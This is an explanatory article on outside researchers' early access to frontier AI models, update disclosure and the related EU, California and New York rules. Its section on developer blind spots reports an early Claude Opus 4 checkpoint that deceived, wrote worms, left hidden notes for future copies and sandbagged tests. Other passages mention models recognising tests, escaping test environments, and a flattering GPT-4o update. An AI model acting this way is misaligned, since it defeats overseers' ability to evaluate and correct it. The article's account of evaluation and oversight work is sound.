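# Early access for researchers to new AI models and public disclosure of model updates

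## What early access and update notices are

Early access means that people outside the company that built an AI model can use it before its public release. An update notice is a public statement that a model already in use has changed. Both practices mainly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, which a small number of companies build. Outsiders can use early access to examine a model for themselves, and update notices to learn when the company has changed the model they examined.

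### From training to daily use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of a general-purpose model into six stages. Developers first gather and clean the data. In pre-training, they train a neural network on very large amounts of text, images or audio for weeks or months, which produces a base model with broad but unrefined abilities. In post-training, they train it further on chosen examples and reward the outputs they want, alternating training with tests until the results meet their specification. They then build the model into a system, as OpenAI did with GPT-5 and ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. The last two stages are deployment and, for as long as the product is in use, monitoring and updates.

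A developer saves the state of a model at many points during its development. Each saved state is a checkpoint, and checkpoints of the same model can differ a good deal in what they can do and what they refuse. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its abilities, tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) compares two versions from those seven months, an early one tuned to follow instructions and the launch version, which was trained further to be helpful and harmless. The early version posed greater risks in areas such as planning attacks. A test result therefore means little unless readers know which checkpoint was tested.

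"Deployment" can mean either internal use by a company's own staff or release to the public. Internal use can start well before anyone else has access, and public release may never follow. To release a model publicly, a company either publishes the weights (the numbers set by training), so that anyone can download and run the model, or keeps them and offers access through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send requests to the model.

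After releasing a model, developers continue to fine-tune it, connect it to newer data and revise the software around it, often under the same name. A snapshot is a fixed, dated version of a model, while an alias is a name that the developer can point to a newer version. A program sends its requests to an endpoint, the address of one model at one provider. If those requests specify an alias, the model that responds may change from one day to the next, even though the program's own code stays the same.

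### Two gaps in what outsiders know

One gap in public knowledge comes before a model's release. For GPT-4 it lasted seven months, during which OpenAI kept the model confidential. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the public knows least about models that companies use internally, although trade secrets sometimes justify withholding information. Some risks arise during this period. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that developers should test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. Outside testers have usually gotten access later than that. Until recently, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), they often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before the public did. By then, to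 take one of Apollo's examples, a model could already have tampered with the training of its successor.

The other gap opens after release and reopens with every change to the model. A system card records how a model behaved at launch, so after several updates its test results may describe a version that few users can still reach. If the provider makes a silent (unannounced) update, outsiders have no particular reason to run the tests again. Most such changes are presumably harmless, but in April 2025 an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter ChatGPT users, and OpenAI had to withdraw it. Updates also make research harder to replicate. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that independent replication depends on access to the same model even after newer versions have replaced it.

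A developer can handle early access well and update notices badly, or the reverse. Even if outside researchers test a model for three months before launch, users won't learn from that testing about a change made the week after launch. A log of every update still begins only with the first public version.

### How far into the model a tester can reach

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, a tester sends prompts and reads the outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Grey-box access adds some internal quantities, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word or word fragment. White-box access gives the tester full access to the model, including its weights, its activations (the intermediate values it computes for a given input) and the ability to fine-tune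 it (train it further). Developers often give only black-box access, and they give evaluators days rather than the weeks they would like.

Developers separately choose which version of the model to give a tester. OpenAI has given outside experts access to helpful-only versions, which it trains to answer any request, including harmful ones, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. A tester with a helpful-only version may still see only its outputs.

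### Four kinds of outside work

"Red teaming" properly means an attack in which a tester tries to get past a model's safeguards, giving the developer a list of weaknesses to fix. Developers have also used the term for almost any contact between an outside expert and an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) separates red teaming in the proper sense from two other kinds of work.

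In an independent evaluation, an outside team uses its own methods to find out what a model can do or tends to do. For GPT-5, such teams examined areas including long autonomous tasks, deception and offensive hacking. Sometimes the necessary experiment is too large for outsiders to run. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned them itself to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make them, and asked outside assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks.

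Expert probing relies on specialists' judgement. OpenAI gave a panel of specialists a helpful-only model, let them devise their own biological scenarios, and had them score how much its guidance would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. Their scores draw on real-world experience in a way that a fixed test can't, but another panel might well score the same model differently.

Open-ended research access need not inform a decision about a release. The researcher picks the question, may need months, and often studies models that are already released. Bucknall and Trager interviewed AI researchers for *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023) and found that some had dropped whole lines of work because they lacked access to suitable models. Researchers can also get this kind of access before release, as in OpenAI's application round of December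 2024.

AI Lab Watch, a blog that followed companies' safety practices, estimated in 2024 that a red teamer typically spent about 10 hours on a model, whereas evaluators brought test suites that had taken them about 10,000 hours to develop. Both figures are one observer's round numbers, but reporting on GPT-4 gives some support to the lower one. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that the outside experts each spent 10 to 40 hours on the model over several months. With about 50 experts, that comes to between 500 and 2,000 hours in total. Most of the experts the newspaper interviewed received about $100 an hour.

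System cards have tended to blur these differences. In the one for GPT-4, OpenAI called everyone who did stress testing, boundary testing or red teaming a "red teamer", and conceded in a footnote that it needed clearer terms, partly to avoid "false assurances". Over a year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) still used the label for exploring what the model could do, assessing new risks and stress-testing safeguards. Sixty-five red teamers worked on the final candidates, but that figure alone does not show whether any of them measured a dangerous capability with a method of their own.

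### Early access for customers

Companies also give customers early access, for other reasons. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes both kinds of access for the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. From March 2023 Be My Eyes, which builds tools for visually impaired people, piloted the model in its app, at first with nearly 200 blind and low-vision testers and by September with 16,000. More than a thousand other testers joined a developer trial, and OpenAI sampled their traffic to see how they used the model to identify people, get medical advice or solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots. Separately, OpenAI had outside experts look for failures in areas such as disinformation and hateful content.

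The customers did produce safety findings. Testers at Be My Eyes reported that the model confidently made basic mistakes, such as telling one of them that a menu listed an item that was not there, and they noticed such errors becoming rarer during the trial. But because the testers were using the product for its intended purpose, the pilot could not show the worst that the model might do if someone misused it. When a developer announces that "trusted partners" have had early access, it may mean firms that were preparing their own products for the launch.

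### Origins

The idea behind most of these arrangements is older than ChatGPT. Around 2020, AI researchers were debating whether a laboratory should release or withhold the code and weights of a risky model. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued that this question was too narrow because a model is a tool as well as a piece of information. Information is easy to pass on and impossible to recall, and a developer cannot limit a model to beneficial uses by choosing how much information to release. For example, Microsoft researchers had published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found a substitute online had the full chatbot, while the rest could not produce any text.

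Shevlane proposed that developers let people use a model without giving them the information behind it. This requires use controls, which set who may use the model and for what, and modification controls, which prevent users from altering or rebuilding it to escape those rules. Both are easier to maintain when the model stays on the developer's servers, as in the early example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users reached through an API.

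Structured access began as a way to restrict public use of models. Shevlane suggested only in passing that it could also serve scrutiny, by letting academics remotely run interpretability tests (tests of how a model works inside) on a model that remained private. Bucknall and Trager made scrutiny their main subject. They asked what minimum access each kind of research needs, and proposed a "research API" with output probabilities and fine-tuning. They also wanted researchers to know which model they were using and to be able to keep using it after newer ones appeared, which is much of what good update practice now has to provide.

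One objection to structured access is that the developer decides who may study the model. Shevlane replied that governments could regulate these decisions or other bodies could make them. OpenAI decided who got early access to GPT-4. It began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and acknowledged that they typically had ties to English-speaking, Western countries. It also gave several early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR, to test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. ARC found those versions ineffective at the task. But it could not fine-tune them, and it never had access to the version OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and solved problems better. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require both fine-tuning and testing the released version.

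One participant later recalled an even more discreet programme that gave perhaps five to ten researchers API access to particular versions of GPT-4 before release, under an agreement not to mention that the programme existed. This is one person's recollection, and no document supports it.

After that the practice seemed to lapse. In 2024 AI Lab Watch reported that METR had evaluated GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 and seemed to have had no special access since, although many people in AI safety assumed it routinely saw new models early. The blog found only one recent case of an evaluator testing a model before release. Google DeepMind had shared Gemini models with outside groups, apparently including the UK's AI Safety Institute, but with the safety training in place and without permission to fine-tune. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the blog wrote "Currently nothing".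 Several companies had used external red teaming, as they had promised the White House, but AI Lab Watch did not count this as a substitute. Its survey relied on public information and would have missed confidential programmes, though confidential testing does little for public accountability.

Practice had changed considerably by late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named four organisations as embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the developer with access to internal systems. Developers still set limits on access and publication. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the OpenAI pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access its chief executive had promised.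 METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) kept its main conclusions, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

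## Why give outsiders access before release

A developer knows its own model better than outsiders do and has more staff and computing power to test it, but supporters of early access argue that outsiders are still worth letting in. Outsiders have less stake in a good result, look for different failures, can vouch for claims that the public cannot check, and can warn people who need time to prepare. Many of these supporters work for organisations that would get the access, so their arguments also deserve some suspicion, as developers' claims do.

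### The developer's conflict of interest

The company that tests a model also earns money by releasing it, and a bad result can delay the launch or oblige the company to pay for new safeguards. In Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, the policy researcher Peter Wildeford complains that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". Company staff choose the tests, decide what counts as a worrying score and write up the results, and at each step an honest employee under deadline pressure may lean towards the convenient answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely reveals whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

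Developers' interest in their own results is a good reason to doubt them, but it supports early access only if outsiders are freer of that interest, which is less certain. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), developers largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret it. Evaluators who want access to future models also have a reason to stay on good terms with the developers.

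To protect evaluators' independence, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The Forum asks developers not to own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. It also asks for funding that would continue after an unflattering result. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds large gaps in the Forum's more detailed standard, AEF-1. Its employment check misses past consulting and pending job offers, and none of its rules can remove the hope of future access. Rules about ownership and payment would not stop Bak-Coleman's hypothetical evaluator, who receives a job offer from the company during the evaluation, worries about never being invited back, and writes a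 favourable report.

### Blind spots in the developer's own tests

People write tests for the failures they have already imagined. Outside researchers with different backgrounds and tools will imagine other failures, and if they do so before launch, the developer can still retrain the model.

Anthropic gave this reason for hiring Apollo Research, which specialises in deceptive behaviour by AI models, to test an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Apollo put the model into invented situations in which deceiving people would serve its goal. Most of the system prompts (the standing instructions at the top of a conversation) told it to pursue that goal "at any cost". According to Apollo's summary, which Anthropic printed in the model's system card, the checkpoint engaged in more strategic deception than any frontier model Apollo had studied. It tried to write self-spreading worms, fabricated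 legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. When it found evidence that a high score would lead to its withdrawal, it could deliberately score low, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice and that the model was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way, but it still advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even internally.

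Anthropic said Apollo's findings "largely mirrored" what its own staff had seen, and attributed most of the behaviour to the checkpoint's tendency to obey harmful system prompts. While investigating that problem, staff found they had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset containing such prompts. They did not think this was the sole cause, and fixing the problem took several changes to training. It is unclear whether Apollo's advice changed Anthropic's plans or only matched them.

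Anthropic had no results from the same tests on the final model. It believed that the released Opus 4 behaved roughly like other deployed models, based on similar scenarios of its own. Apollo had seen an earlier checkpoint than outside testers usually got, but all the evidence that the fix had worked came from Anthropic. A developer that gives outsiders access early enough to fix a problem also needs to let them test the fix.

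In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tried another way of finding blind spots, by running their internal safety tests on each other's models. These were models already on public release, so the exercise is evidence about the value of other people's tests and not about early access as such. Each company relaxed some of the external safeguards that would have interfered. OpenAI (2025), in *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*, reported on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4:

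- When a user's request conflicted with the system prompt, the Claude models kept to the system prompt slightly better than OpenAI's o3 and much better than its other models.
- They resisted jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, less well than o3 and o4-mini.
- In tests of hallucination (stating false things as fact) they refused to answer as much as 70% of the time, whereas o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes.
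- In tests for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals the developer did not intend, Sonnet 4 and o3 did best overall. Opus 4 did worse with its reasoning switched on than without it.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's models and judged o3 the most robust, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to cooperate with misuse. Neither company's models appeared seriously misaligned.

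OpenAI found Anthropic's results mostly reassuring. They matched its internal findings about its reasoning models, and the weaknesses generally fell in areas it was already working on. Anthropic's tests also added coverage, with scenarios on subjects such as whistleblowing and "Spirituality & Gratitude". By the time the two companies published, OpenAI had launched GPT-5, which it described as much improved on several of these points.

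In both cases, the outsiders mainly confirmed what the developer said it already knew. This supports the blind-spot argument less than its advocates might expect, although a developer has a reason to say that nothing surprised it. The April 2025 GPT-4o update, which made the model flatter users, is a clearer example of a blind spot because OpenAI's own tests failed to catch the problem. Transformer suggests that external experts might have caught it if they had been able to test the update.

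### Checking what a developer claims

Even when outsiders discover no new problems, they can check safety claims that the public can't. Part of the evidence for a safety claim is often confidential for good reasons, so readers have to take the claim on trust or ignore it. An outsider can read the confidential material and publish only a verdict on whether it supports the claim. Apollo Research makes this case for outside reviews of training runs, and the industry accepts a version of it. The Frontier Model Forum is an association of frontier developers, and its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) lists confirming safety claims among the uses of outside assessment, along with independent methods and extra expertise.

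Without access before release, outsiders have to rely on what the developer has written. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with a standard for describing chemical and biological tests. Such a comparison can show which details are missing but can't provide them. The problem is worst for models that nobody outside the company can use. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science*, Holz credits the companies for disclosing this but notes that outsiders could not have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened.

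METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is the best example of what an outside check can achieve. METR had also reviewed an earlier report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from the company's deployed models to be very low. Anthropic published that independent review alongside the report. In the February report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR examined that section using non-public material.

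In May 2026 METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about how people inside the company used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, the framing was poor, and METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research well before fully automating it. METR wrote that, on Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low.

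METR still accepted the report's conclusion but rejected the evidence offered for it. Since the release of Opus 4.6, METR's own evaluations had suggested that the model could not do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it was automating one. A developer defending its own report has little reason to separate the conclusion from the evidence, and a reader without the confidential material would struggle to do so. METR also prepared a second review for a revised version of the report that it expected Anthropic to publish, so the criticism seems to have had some effect on the text.

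Some of what persuaded METR became available only after release, so an honest verdict on launch day might have been "not shown". Anthropic gave METR wider access later in 2026, which counts against the fear that critics lose access. But METR had endorsed the overall conclusion, and how a developer would treat an evaluator who rejected it remains untested.

### Time for others to prepare

A developer may learn that a model has a dangerous ability months before releasing it to the public. Defenders outside the company, such as biosecurity experts and government officials, need time to respond, and they can use those months if they learn of the ability when the developer does. Transformer applies this reasoning to a model that can explain new routes to biological weapons, and Wildeford wants companies to disclose such abilities closer to when they notice them.

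Early access gives other people advance notice only if the testers may talk about what they find. Evaluators bound to secrecy could study a model for three months without warning anyone else. Giving a government body access can help more directly, because it can warn other officials. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has testing agreements with five developers, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*.

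### Whether anyone acts on the findings

A finding protects people only if the developer or someone else acts on it. Stephen Casper and colleagues looked for evidence of such action in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, 2026). They collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026, and classified 211 as adverse because they might indicate a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published frameworks. For 154 (86%) of the 179 that met their criteria for significant risk, the company had publicly documented no specific and proportionate response that it attributed to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 in some form, but took binding action on only one.

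Developers may well act more often than the 86% figure suggests, because a company that repaired a fault without ever saying who had found it would count as not responding. But outsiders can't verify that they do, and verification was supposed to be one of the benefits. Torchbearer Community's *Evaluating AI Capabilities* takes the objection further, arguing that even a trustworthy warning matters only if someone has a duty to act on it. Anthropic had no evident duty to follow Apollo's advice on Opus 4. A developer can answer part of this objection on its own by publishing its response next to each finding.

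### When access passes for evidence

In September 2026 the leading developers promised outside evaluators access to their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examined how to make sure that the results would be useful. The statement "independent experts had access to the model" describes a procedure, but customers and politicians can easily hear it as "independent experts found the model safe". A developer might then gain the public's trust by granting access, regardless of what the evaluators were able to do with it.

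Evaluators share this worry. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Secrecy makes the problem worse. The Cato Institute (2026) criticised a White House early-access plan under which the public would not learn who the "trusted partners" were or what criteria they used, so independent scholars could not verify anything.

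Apollo would remedy this by organising the work around specific safety claims. The developer states a claim, and the evaluator tries to verify or falsify it and reports publicly. Readers then learn what the evaluator concluded as well as the evaluator's position relative to the developer. Brundage and colleagues would also give every audit one of four assurance levels, based on how much the auditor had to take the company's word for. They put the best current practice at the lowest level. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible.

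### An immature science

If an evaluator gets a model to write working attack software, that shows the model can do it, but if the evaluator fails, a more skilled or more patient one might still succeed. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues more generally that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound, and that they can't reliably predict what later models will do.

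Models can also notice that they are being tested, and Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model could then behave well until release. Anthropic's automated search of 414 simulated conversations with the final Opus 4 found five in which the model might have recognised the situation as artificial. For the smaller Sonnet 4, it found 18. These numbers are low, but they include only suspicions that a model put into words, and Anthropic said it lacked the data to judge whether models behave differently in simulations and in reality.

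The cross-company exercise had more ordinary problems. Some of OpenAI's prompts came from attacks on its own models, so they may have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. In one jailbreak test, the Claude models matched o3 only after OpenAI accounted for the automatic grader's mistakes. Anthropic's team wrote that "the science of alignment evaluations is new and far from mature", as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*.

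Developers and outsiders depend on the same science of testing, and its limits restrict what an outsider can honestly report. Outsiders with early access can give a developer reasons to stop and fix something, but they can't certify that a model is safe because their tests found no problems. These limits affect reviews of a developer's reasoning less. For example, METR didn't need better testing methods to notice that Anthropic had miscounted a survey answer.

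### Cost, and duties tied to release

Outside testing takes time for both developers and evaluators. The developer has to prepare access and answer questions, and in the weeks before a launch this work falls to safety staff who are already busy. OpenAI found the exchange with Anthropic fairly straightforward to run, but thought that shared software and standards would make later rounds easier. Evaluators can also lack resources. In Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, a founder of the US federal AI safety effort recalls that its team needed to work inside the laboratories but lacked the funding and access to do so.

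The drawbacks of outside testing become more serious once a law or company policy makes it a condition of release. Release is a convenient time to require it, because developers already run tests and write a system card then. But companies are racing to launch, so they are likely to rush anything that stands in the way. A requirement tied to release also leaves out models in internal use, where some of the gravest risks may arise, and may suggest that a model is harmless until customers have it. It could also encourage a company to keep its strongest models to itself for longer, which would leave outsiders knowing less than before.

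One alternative is to report on a fixed schedule, such as every quarter, and to include unreleased models that are well ahead of the public ones. This relieves the pressure at launch, but a company will sometimes rely on results from an older model as evidence about a newer one, which is reasonable only while progress is gradual and the safeguards have several months' margin. Another alternative is to test when the risk may have risen. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has proposed testing when a model in training passes the previous state of the art, when a deployed system changes significantly, and when outside advances give users new ways to draw out a system's abilities.

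Evaluators can examine the company as well as the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most outside evaluations have had no access to a developer's live internal systems, which makes the developer's internal safeguards hard to judge. Apollo Research points out that much of the risk depends on those safeguards, for example on whether the company's monitoring covers every place where it runs a model. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to include internal use, information security and how a company makes safety decisions. This is a strong objection to making release the only trigger for outside scrutiny, but a company that gives evaluators access throughout the year can still ask them for a final check before launch.

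### A few evaluators or many researchers

Only a few evaluators should check confidential claims, because they have to see material that the developer cannot show widely, and each additional person adds a security risk. Apollo Research argues that detecting scheming takes skills that do little for a developer's products, so a specialist organisation can build them once and use them at several companies, provided that such reviews become normal practice. There should still be more than one evaluator because of the conflict of interest, since a developer can more easily put pressure on a single organisation. The AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to embed several evaluators and let them say publicly where they disagree.

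The best reason to give many researchers access is that a small group of evaluators will have blind spots. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for reporting flaws in AI systems, argues that a large pool of researchers who aren't under contract covers more ground, has no conflicts of interest and reacts quickly to new problems. It treats an evaluator under contract as a "second party", and by that definition Apollo's work on Opus 4 was not independent. Specialists also leave out whole subjects. CAISI tests for security risks, while Tech Policy Press wants independent researchers to study topics such as privacy and information integrity as well.

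Much of this wider research can happen after release. Researchers can study privacy failures in a public model, and those who respond quickly to new problems mostly work on ones users have already encountered. These researchers need permission to test models more than they need early access. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third Party AI Research* describes companies that restrict accounts, block requests and limit what their models can do, which keeps researchers from finding faults. The argument from preparation time does not favor either group, because the people who most need advance warning are officials and biosecurity experts, many of whom will never test a model themselves.

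## What laws and public pledges require

The EU, California and New York have passed laws for developers of the most capable models, while the US federal government has relied on agreements and pledges. Only the EU's rules call for independent evaluators to test a model before release, and that provision is in a code that companies can decline to sign. The two state laws require developers to publish information about a model but not to give outsiders access to it. Developers must inform a regulator or publish a new report after some updates, but none of these rules requires them to tell users about every change.

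### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced ones. Independent experts wrote a code of practice that explains how to meet these duties. The European Commission describes the code as voluntary in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, while others have to show it another way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories.

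The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to fully assess a model's systemic risks before placing it on the market. Signatories must also ensure that qualified independent evaluators test the model, in addition to their own staff, and give these evaluators "adequate access, information, time, and other resources".

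The standard is therefore "adequate" access. This includes, "as appropriate", access to the model's activations, its raw output scores, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version. Samwald and colleagues define "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk. On that definition, a developer can withhold white-box access from an evaluator whose tests don't use it, but inconvenience alone is not a good reason to withhold a helpful-only version. The developer first decides what access is appropriate. It must then describe the access it gave in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, or arrange for the evaluators to describe it to the Office.

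Evaluators must also have time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a period that suits most risks and methods. Because this is only an example, a developer could defend a shorter period for a familiar test. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which miclchen compiled with an AI model's help, lists several periods of about a week or less.

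A signatory can release a model without outside testing in two situations, and must justify doing so in the Model Report. One is that it looked early for qualified evaluators but failed to appoint any. The code suggests searching through a public call open for 20 business days. In that case, the developer must treat the lack of outside testing as additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

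The other exception covers a "similarly safe or safer" model, which the developer compares with an older reference model. To qualify, the new model has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm in question.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk.
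- The developer knows of no other difference, including in the model's behaviour or safeguards, that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially.

The developer applies these conditions to each risk separately, so a model could need outside testing for hacking but not for biological weapons. The exception makes sense for small revisions, since repeating every test would take up evaluators' time for little gain. But any model that was on the market before the code was published in July 2025 can serve as the reference, even if nobody outside the company has ever tested it, provided that the developer knows it well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

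After release, the code also requires signatories to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version, its chain of thought and the matching version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must publish criteria for choosing among applicants and may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the code's rules of conduct. The exception for similarly safe models applies here too. Of all these rules, this one comes closest to opening models to a wider group of researchers, but it does not provide access before launch.

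### Updates under the EU code

A signatory must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. Samwald and colleagues list examples, such as a serious incident or a material change in the model's capabilities, "propensities" (what it tends to do) or "affordances" (what its tools and surroundings allow it to do). They name further post-training as one cause of such a change. If a signatory deliberately makes a change that requires an updated report, it must finish the report and a new risk assessment before releasing the change.

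For its most capable models, a developer must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. The developer can skip this if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed, if a more capable model will be released within a month, or if the model is similarly safe for every risk the developer has identified. The fixed schedule is useful because small updates can add up to a large change even if no single update requires a report.

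These reports go to the regulator, the AI Office, which receives an updated report within five business days of the developer's final approval. The office may allow up to 15 more business days if the developer sends an interim version. Each update has to include a changelog, a dated note of what changed in the report and why. The developer has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove sensitive commercial information from it. For a similarly safe model, the developer doesn't have to publish a summary. A developer could therefore follow the code without telling its customers about a change it had described in detail to the AI Office.

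The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement was to start a year later, on 2 August 2026, when it could begin to request information, demand access to models and order recalls. By December 2026 the Commission had held these powers for only four months, so developers had had little chance to learn what the AI Office would accept as "adequate". Developers who sign the code cannot be certain that they comply either, because the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

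### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main requirement, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, is that a developer publish a transparency report on its website before it releases a frontier model for the first time or deploys "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The report can come out at the same time as the model, since developers must publish "by the time they deploy" (DLA Piper, 2025), so the law does not require developers to give outsiders advance notice.

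The law mainly addresses catastrophic risk. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) summarises this as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage, for example because a model helped someone make a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control.

SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". A developer could measure a modification by the computing power spent on retraining, the change in test scores or the change in behaviour, and these measures can give different answers. A short round of fine-tuning uses little computing power but can remove most of a model's refusals. The law's purpose suggests that a modification is substantial when it affects catastrophic risk, but the report also has to cover ordinary facts about the model, which suggests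 a broader reading. The law uses a similar phrase, "material modification", for changes to a developer's safety framework, the document describing how it manages catastrophic risk, rather than to the model. A developer that makes such a change has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. DLA Piper notes that the law does not define this phrase either.

Many updates fall in the uncertain area. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article based on research by The Future Society, examined 143 changelogs that Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI published between October 2023 and January 2025. It classed 61.1% of the updates as potentially increasing systemic risk and only 4.8% as focused on improving safety or security. The 61.1% figure is generous because it includes updates that only made a model available in more places, such as the launch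 of the Gemini app on iPhones. But the article also found that updated models were on average 10.2% more accurate on graduate-level questions and 32.3% more accurate on mathematical reasoning than their first releases. It recommends clear thresholds for when an update needs a new risk assessment, which SB 53 does not provide.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended act closely resembles SB 53 but differs in a few important ways.

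The amending bill, from the New York State Senate (2026), uses the same phrase, "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", but does not define it. A large developer must explain in its own published framework how it decides that a model is "substantially modified enough" to need a new report. Two companies could therefore make the same change to similar models, and only one might have to report it. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified models but need not explain how they recognise one.

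The basic report includes details such as the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It can meet these requirements in a system card. Its framework must also describe how it uses third parties to assess risks. None of this requires a company to give an evaluator access, so it could validly report that no outside evaluators took part.

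A developer does not "deploy" a model by giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate it, so an evaluator can start work before any report exists. But a pilot in which customers use the model in their own products seems to count as deployment. If so, the developer should publish the report before the pilot begins, which may be months before the general launch.

New York also requires large developers to send a new office in the Department of Financial Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another schedule agreed with the state. They are exempt from public-records requests, so they reach officials but not independent researchers.

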